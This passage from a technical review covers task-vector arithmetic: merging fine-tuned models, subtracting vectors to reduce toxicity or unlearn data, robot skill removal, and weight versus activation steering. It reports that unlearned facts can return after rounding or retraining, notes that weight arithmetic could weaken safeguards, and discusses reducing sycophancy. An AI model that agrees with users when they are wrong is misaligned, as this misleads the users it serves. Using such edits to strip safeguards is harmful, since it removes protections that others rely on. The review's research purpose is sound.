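| Ordinary CLIP | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Linear approximation, same task vectors | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Linear approximation, fine-tuned in that form | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Accuracy fell by 14 points, so the linear account is incomplete. But the linear version kept a larger share of its own specialized models' accuracy, which means its tasks interfered less with each other. Fine-tuning the linear version from the start combined low interference with high accuracy.

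Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed weight disentanglement as the condition that addition really needs. A model has this property if each task vector changes its output only on that task's own inputs:

- For an input from task j, the model with all the vectors added gives the same output as the model with only τ_j added, at the same coefficient.
- For an input from none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the original model.

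They measured departures from this ideal by counting how often the combined model's prediction differed from that of a model with only the relevant vector added. For CLIP, this error was small near the original weights and grew when the coefficients exceeded 1. Randomly initialized networks lacked the property, so it seems to come from pre-training.

Disentanglement nearly restates the fact it is meant to explain, which weakens it as an explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues themselves note that it is equivalent to their formal definition of successful task arithmetic. But it does usefully predict that adding all eight vectors at λ = 1 would match every specialized model if the model were perfectly disentangled. The best values of λ are usually well below 1, so real models are only partly disentangled.

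Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, looked for a cause of weight disentanglement. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and suppose that different tasks depend on entirely separate features. On an input from the first task, the gradient is then zero for every column that task does not use, and fine-tuning on the second task changes only the second task's columns. Every column therefore contributes zero to the product τ₂·∇f(x), and the interference disappears. They also prove that columns serving different tasks must be perpendicular, and found angles close to 90° throughout a CLIP model.

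The proof relies on the linear approximation that failed to account for CLIP's results. Random columns would also be nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks rarely use separate features in practice. To address this, they penalize overlap between the columns of the weight change during fine-tuning, and they report that this improves several merging methods. The theory describes one way addition can succeed, but it does not show that ordinary models work this way.

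### Merging current language models

Most of the early evidence comes from CLIP and T5, with tasks that the researchers chose. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged models that had been fine-tuned for overlapping or conflicting purposes. They downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. They combined random subsets with six merging methods and scored the results on sixteen standard benchmarks. The table shows the results for task arithmetic, averaged over the four models.

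| Fine-tuned versions combined | Results that beat the original model | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Hitit and colleagues concluded that only task arithmetic gave reliable gains, usually of less than one point. More elaborate methods had little effect or made results worse. TIES-Merging, which discards small weight changes and those that go against the majority's direction, gained 0.13 points when merging twelve versions. Iso-C, which equalizes the strength of the main directions in the summed task vectors, lost 5.4 points.

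According to the appendix, the software divided each sum by the number of models, so the winning "task arithmetic" was a plain average in which each of twelve vectors had a coefficient of 1/12. If twelve vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is 29% as long as any one of them, so the merged model stays close to the original. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The study is therefore good evidence for averaging many models but poor evidence for adding their vectors with the coefficients that worked for CLIP.

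The comparison with the best single fine-tuned version is also less convincing than the comparison with the original model. For Qwen3-4B, the paper lists 75% of the single versions as beating the best one, which is impossible. This error does not affect a negative result for Llama 3.1 8B, where no merge of four or more versions matched a fine-tuned version that was already available.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, asked whether merged models keep their specialized skills. They fine-tuned each of eight language models, the largest with 14 billion weights, separately on eight language-understanding tasks, then merged the eight versions of each model. With task arithmetic, the merged models lost an average of 13.6% to 34.4% of the specialized versions' accuracy, depending on the model.

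Losses varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 97.1% to 95.2%. On WNLI, a test of pronoun understanding with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 11.3%, far worse than guessing. Another test used 25 random groups of eight small fine-tuned add-ons for Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score.

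Cao and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks matters much more than the choice of merging method. Their statistical tests found a very strong effect of task and no significant effect of method. They slightly overstate this, because DARE, which randomly drops part of each vector, lost 62.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, while task arithmetic lost 17.0%. But the same tasks tended to fail across the other methods.

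They also tested what predicts failure, using all 28 pairs of tasks on Qwen2.5-3B. Cosine similarity between task vectors did not significantly predict the loss from task arithmetic (p = 0.30). This is further evidence against the orthogonality account, although 28 pairs may be too few to detect a modest effect. The distance between the two models' hidden states (their internal representations of the same inputs) did predict the loss (p = 0.006). Part of the reason is geometric, since any single model's hidden states must be at least half that distance from those of one of the two models. In one group of eight tasks, replacing the least compatible task cut the worst loss from 70.8% to 17.8%.

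These findings are compatible with the small gains reported by Hitit and colleagues, who measured general ability against the original model. Cao and colleagues instead measured each specialized skill against a model trained for it. Averaging many models can slightly improve general ability while losing much of each specialized skill.

### Tuning coefficients or training the weights

Choosing λ requires held-out examples, usually with labels. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether engineers should train on those examples instead. A search over coefficients can reach only combinations of the existing task vectors, which make up a tiny part of weight space. The researchers call this restriction implicit regularization because it limits how closely the model can fit the held-out data. They compared the search with ordinary training that started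 from the merged model and could move the weights in any direction. The table gives average scores for task arithmetic.

| Use of the held-out data | CLIP ViT-B/32, nine tasks | Qwen3-4B, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one shared coefficient | 62.4 | 80.0 |
| Search for the best separate coefficients | 65.1 | 81.1 |
| Train the merged model | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Train the original model, with no merging | 78.5 | 70.1 |

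Merging contributed little for CLIP, as just training the original model on the held-out examples beat every combination of task vectors by more than 13 points. CLIP's gain from training depended on leaving the slice, since accuracy did not improve when the researchers kept only the part of the training update within it. For Qwen3-4B, merging supplied most of the skill, and training added a few points.

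Staying within the slice did not reliably preserve other skills either. On a programming test that none of the fine-tuned models targeted, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.7% before merging and 21.7% after. Training the merged model raised the score to 50.0%, even though the training data came only from the four target tasks. But with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, training lowered the merged model's programming score from 32.3% to 26.7%.

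Training takes more computation than trying a few coefficients on an image model, and it can overfit. With nine image tasks, training scored higher than choosing a coefficient even with one example per class (68.4% to 62.4%). Choosing a coefficient worked better when there were only two tasks and very few examples.

Merging has a clearer advantage when people want the same skills or preferences in many different proportions. No single set of coefficients is then best for everyone, and computing a new weighted sum takes far less compute than a new training run for each user. *Personalized Soups* (2024), by Joel Jang and eight coauthors including Hajishirzi, combines language models' weights after training to suit individual users, extending her work on merging from separate tasks to alignment. Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of merging to balance several preferences at once.

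## Subtracting task vectors to reduce unwanted behavior

An engineer can fine-tune a model to do something unwanted, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original weights. With λ written here as a positive number, the edit is

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

Subtracting a task vector from the pretrained model moves the weights outside the segment between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so only experiments can show whether the edited model still works. Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on toxic text and image recognition.

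### The toxicity experiment

The researchers used GPT-2, a family of small language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned each model on the comments rated above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. After five passes through this data, 57% of GPT-2 Large's outputs were toxic, up from 4.8%. They then subtracted the task vector from the original model, scaling it by eleven values of λ from 0 to 1.

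To choose λ, they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N tokens (words or pieces of words), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

The researchers used the largest λ that kept perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles within 0.5 of the original model's. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16. They then generated 1,000 texts with the edited model from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", which was meant to provoke toxic output, and scored the texts for toxicity with the automatic classifier Detoxify. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

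| Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

Subtraction reduced the number of toxic texts by five sixths and raised perplexity slightly. The random vector changed nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the toxic comments less probable, produced no toxic text only because it destroyed the model's ability to write.

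The strongest alternative to subtraction is fine-tuning on comments rated below 0.2 for toxicity. The fine-tuned model produced 18 toxic texts in 1,000, compared with 8 after subtraction. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The comparison also slightly favors subtraction, because the researchers tuned λ for the task vector but reported the non-toxic model only at full strength.

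Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% with GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% with GPT-2 Small. The drop for Small is 12 texts in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and a random vector alone lowered the rate to 3.2%.

Ilharco and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for measuring toxicity. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the most toxic one. Subtraction made these worst continuations less toxic too, but the researchers saw "significant headroom for improvement", especially on the 1,200 most challenging prompts.

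### Forgetting image tasks

The image experiments used CLIP and the eight tasks from the earlier tests of forgetting and addition, with ImageNet as the control task. For each task, the researchers chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The table shows mean accuracy for ViT-L/14.

| Method | Eight target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
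| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Adding a random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but barely affected accuracy on the target tasks. Subtracting task vectors again worked better on larger models. On the small ViT-B/32, it reduced target-task accuracy only from 48.3% to 24.0%.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes. Scenes and cars resemble ImageNet photographs, so protecting ImageNet accuracy might also have protected accuracy on those tasks. The researchers tested this by dropping related classes from the control task, and the results hardly changed.

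"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also reports fine-tuning CLIP to read text placed over photographs. Subtracting the resulting task vector sharply reduced the larger CLIP models' ability to read such text, but subtraction was less effective at making CLIP forget celebrities' faces.

### Where subtraction works poorly

The weak result on faces fits a limit described in the paper's appendix. The more a task's accuracy rose during fine-tuning, the more it fell after subtraction, and fine-tuning on celebrity faces gave only small gains. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that in such cases the task vector doesn't point in a clear direction of improvement, so reversing it doesn't clearly make the model worse at the task. Subtraction works less well on a behavior that a model already shows strongly, because further training on that behavior adds little.

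This matters for safety because the behaviors most urgent to remove may be those a model already shows strongly. The toxicity experiment was a favorable case because GPT-2 Large produced toxic text only 4.8% of the time, even with a provocative prompt, so fine-tuning had plenty of room to increase its toxicity.

Results in the appendix also weaken the case for subtraction over gradient ascent. The tables compare subtraction at a carefully chosen strength with gradient ascent at full strength. When the researchers instead interpolated between the original CLIP model and the gradient-ascent model, ImageNet accuracy largely recovered, and the trade-offs were better than those from subtraction. They recommend this approach when a model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly. They report this comparison only for images, so it is unclear whether interpolation would also have beaten subtraction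 on toxic text.

Subtraction has a theoretical advantage over full-strength gradient ascent. The loss on an example is −ln p, which grows without limit as the probability p approaches zero, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which moves toward low loss and settles. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task vector method converges and concludes that it is less likely to remove too much, but it also warns that damage accumulates when an engineer removes one thing after another.

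Another theorem, in *Task Vector Bases* (2025), bounds how much subtraction can harm other tasks. The bound is proportional to 3/2 + ε, where ε is the largest cosine similarity between task vectors, and to a constant that is small when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Making the vectors perpendicular lowers the first factor from at most 2.5 to 1.5, so most of the protection comes from small weight changes.

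### Rarer, impossible or forgotten

The statement that subtraction "removes" toxicity could mean any of the following:

- The model produces toxic text less often on average.
- No prompt can make the model produce toxic text.
- The model no longer contains the knowledge needed to produce toxic text.

Ilharco and colleagues measured only how often the models produce toxic text on average. If each text from the edited model has a 0.8% chance of being toxic, a user who requests 25 texts has an 18% chance of getting at least one toxic text. For the original model, at 4.8% per text, that chance is 71%. RealToxicityPrompts is a harder test, but its prompts were fixed in advance. The researchers did not search for new prompts that would make the edited model produce toxic text, or retrain the model to see how quickly the toxicity returned.

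One of the image results is evidence that the edit did not remove all of the model's information about the digits. The ten digits appear about equally often in the handwriting test, so a model that could not tell them apart would score about 10%. The edited ViT-L/14 scored 2.7%, which is possible only if its answers still depend on which digit is in the picture.

### Later tests on language skills

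Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, repeated the subtraction experiments on CLIP and on T5, the Google language model from the addition experiments. They also tested their own method, TaLoS, which fine-tunes only the weights that least influence the original model's outputs. The table gives mean accuracy on the tasks the models were meant to forget.

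| Model | Original | Ordinary task vectors | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.5 | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| T5-Small | 55.7 | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| T5-Base | 53.5 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| T5-Large | 51.7 | 41.5 | 37.2 |

Subtracting task vectors lowered T5's accuracy by only 10 to 13 points, compared with 45 points for CLIP. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network nearly halved CLIP's remaining accuracy but did not help with T5-Large.

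Iurada and colleagues suggest that language skills are harder to remove without harming the control task. Their numbers don't fully support this explanation, because they allowed a 5% loss of control accuracy and T5-Large lost less than 0.5%, from 45.7 to 45.5. Something else must have stopped the target accuracy from falling further. Possible causes include the limit on the coefficients they tried and the accuracy a model can get by guessing on tasks with few possible answers.

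### Tests of unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on specific data. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, concludes that subtraction is effective in theory when the task to remove is unrelated to the tasks to keep, or contradicts them. Facts in a language model rarely meet that condition, because they share words and subjects with other facts.

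In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested subtraction on models with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one model on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, and also trained each on related text that it should keep. To unlearn the articles or books, they trained the model on them for ten more passes, until it overfitted, and subtracted the resulting change in its weights. They compared the result with a model trained only on the text to keep. Scores from 0 to 100 measure overlap with the correct text, so lower scores mean less memorization.

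| Model | News, word for word | News, questions | Books, word for word | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| After subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | 99.7 | 52.4 |
| Never trained on the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |

Subtraction barely changed anything except the answers about the books, and most of that knowledge remained. These results contradict the introduction to the MUSE paper, which calls task vectors especially effective at removing memorization. Gradient ascent reduced all four scores to zero, but it did the same to the score on the text the model was supposed to retain.

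The limit described in the task arithmetic paper would predict this failure. A model that can already recite the books almost perfectly learns little from more training on them, so that training yields a poor task vector. However, MUSE tested only one way of applying the method. Lee and colleagues subtracted the full vector instead of tuning λ, and a larger coefficient might have removed more.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, got better results with newer models. Their benchmark uses facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and tests each fact with both direct questions and questions that require reasoning. A model might fail to name a person's country but still name its continent. Other questions require ruling out alternatives. The middle columns of the next table show the percentage by which subtraction lowered accuracy, so 100 would mean no correct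 answers. The last column shows how many of the apparently forgotten direct answers came back when the researchers rounded the weights.

| Model | Direct questions | Chained facts | Elimination | Returned after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 70.5 | 25.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.0 | 76.8 | 31.6 | 56.8 |

A developer who tested only direct questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten. The rounding result is more worrying, because developers often round weights to make a model cheaper to run. If an edit changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.408, rounding to two decimal places turns both into 0.41 and undoes the edit. Forgotten facts can therefore return without anyone attacking the model. Gradient ascent was even more fragile, with 78% to 86% of the answers returning. None of the six methods in the benchmark combined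 thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning ability.

Further training can also bring knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that retraining could recover more than 88% of what unlearning methods had seemed to remove. That figure is for unlearning methods in general, not task vectors specifically.

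Newer methods try to improve the vector being subtracted. NegMerge, a baseline in *Unmerge* (2026), fine-tunes several models on the data to forget and subtracts only the weight changes whose signs agree across those models. *Unmerge* describes how to learn the vector from the fine-tuned model's weights, without training a separate model on the data to forget.

### Removing skills from robots

An edit that looks harmless in a single prediction can do more damage when a model acts over many steps. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from a model that controls a simulated robot using camera images and written instructions. The robot had ten skills, such as opening a drawer. They subtracted one skill at a time and then tested all ten.

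At λ = 1, subtraction nearly eliminated the target skill in five cases, while the other skills kept an average of 58% of their original success rate. In three cases it failed to remove the target skill, and in the remaining two it made the robot fail at almost everything.

Wang and colleagues then tuned λ for the five removable skills and tested them from new starting positions. Each removed skill failed in all 20 trials, but the other skills kept only 52% of their success on average, ranging from 78% after one edit to 4% after another. Every edit badly damaged at least one unrelated skill. Removing several skills together did more damage, and after removing three or more the robot could do nothing.

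Twenty failures in a row show that success at a skill has become rare, but the true success rate could still be as high as 16%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The researchers also retrained the model on one removed skill, which returned quickly. They concluded that subtraction probably masks the behavior rather than erasing it.

### Separating toxicity from the style of the comments

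Toxic online comments are also short, informal and argumentative, and they favor certain subjects. Fine-tuning on them teaches the model these traits along with toxicity, and subtracting the resulting task vector pushes the model away from all of them. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore occur because the model writes less like an online commenter. The perplexity test would not reveal this change, because it uses Wikipedia articles.

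Subtracting the vector of an opposite fine-tune could fix this. Suppose the researchers also fine-tune GPT-2 on non-toxic comments from the same source. Both vectors should contain the style of online comments, but only one should contain toxicity. The difference between them is

τ_toxic − τ_clean = (θ_toxic − θ_pre) − (θ_clean − θ_pre) = θ_toxic − θ_clean

In a network with two weights, let the toxic vector be (0.30, 0.20) and the clean one (0.30, −0.10). Subtracting the clean vector from the toxic one cancels the shared change in the first weight and leaves (0, 0.30). In real models, the shared changes won't cancel completely. For example, if the toxic comments are more often about politics, the difference will still contain some politics. Pairs of texts that differ only in the behavior should give a purer vector. Ilharco and colleagues did not try subtracting a clean vector from a toxic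 one, but their experiment with Amazon and Yelp reviews used the same algebra.

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger developed the idea as contrastive weight steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite, then add or subtract the difference between the two copies' weights. This reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. It also partly reversed sycophancy that arose as a side effect of fine-tuning for another task, while keeping most of the gains on that task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, use the difference between models trained on contrasting styles to control how strongly a model writes in a given style. The same arithmetic could also weaken a model's safeguards.

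### Weight edits and activation steering

Activation steering can use the same kind of contrast without fine-tuning. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains, a researcher runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as truthful and deceptive ones, and takes the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector. Averaging over many pairs of prompts makes the vector more reliable. The researcher then adds it to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text.

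The two methods have different effects inside the network. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, steering adds a fixed vector v, while a weight edit changes the matrix by ΔW:

Steering: Wx + v

Weight edit: (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The steering term v is the same for every input, whereas the weight-edit term ΔWx depends on x, so it can be large for some inputs and close to zero for others. A weight edit could therefore target a behavior more selectively, but this isn't guaranteed.

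Fierro and Roger found that weight steering often generalized further than activation steering, giving stronger control on inputs unlike the training data before the model's general abilities declined. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) identifies conditions under which activation steering can approximately reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, but finds that the two methods also have different effects. It proposes training weight updates and activation shifts together.

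A steering vector can also be turned into a weight edit. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that strong steering makes a model less useful because it applies the same push everywhere, while many behaviors depend on only a few components. Their method uses the steering vector to find those components and edits their weights without fine-tuning.
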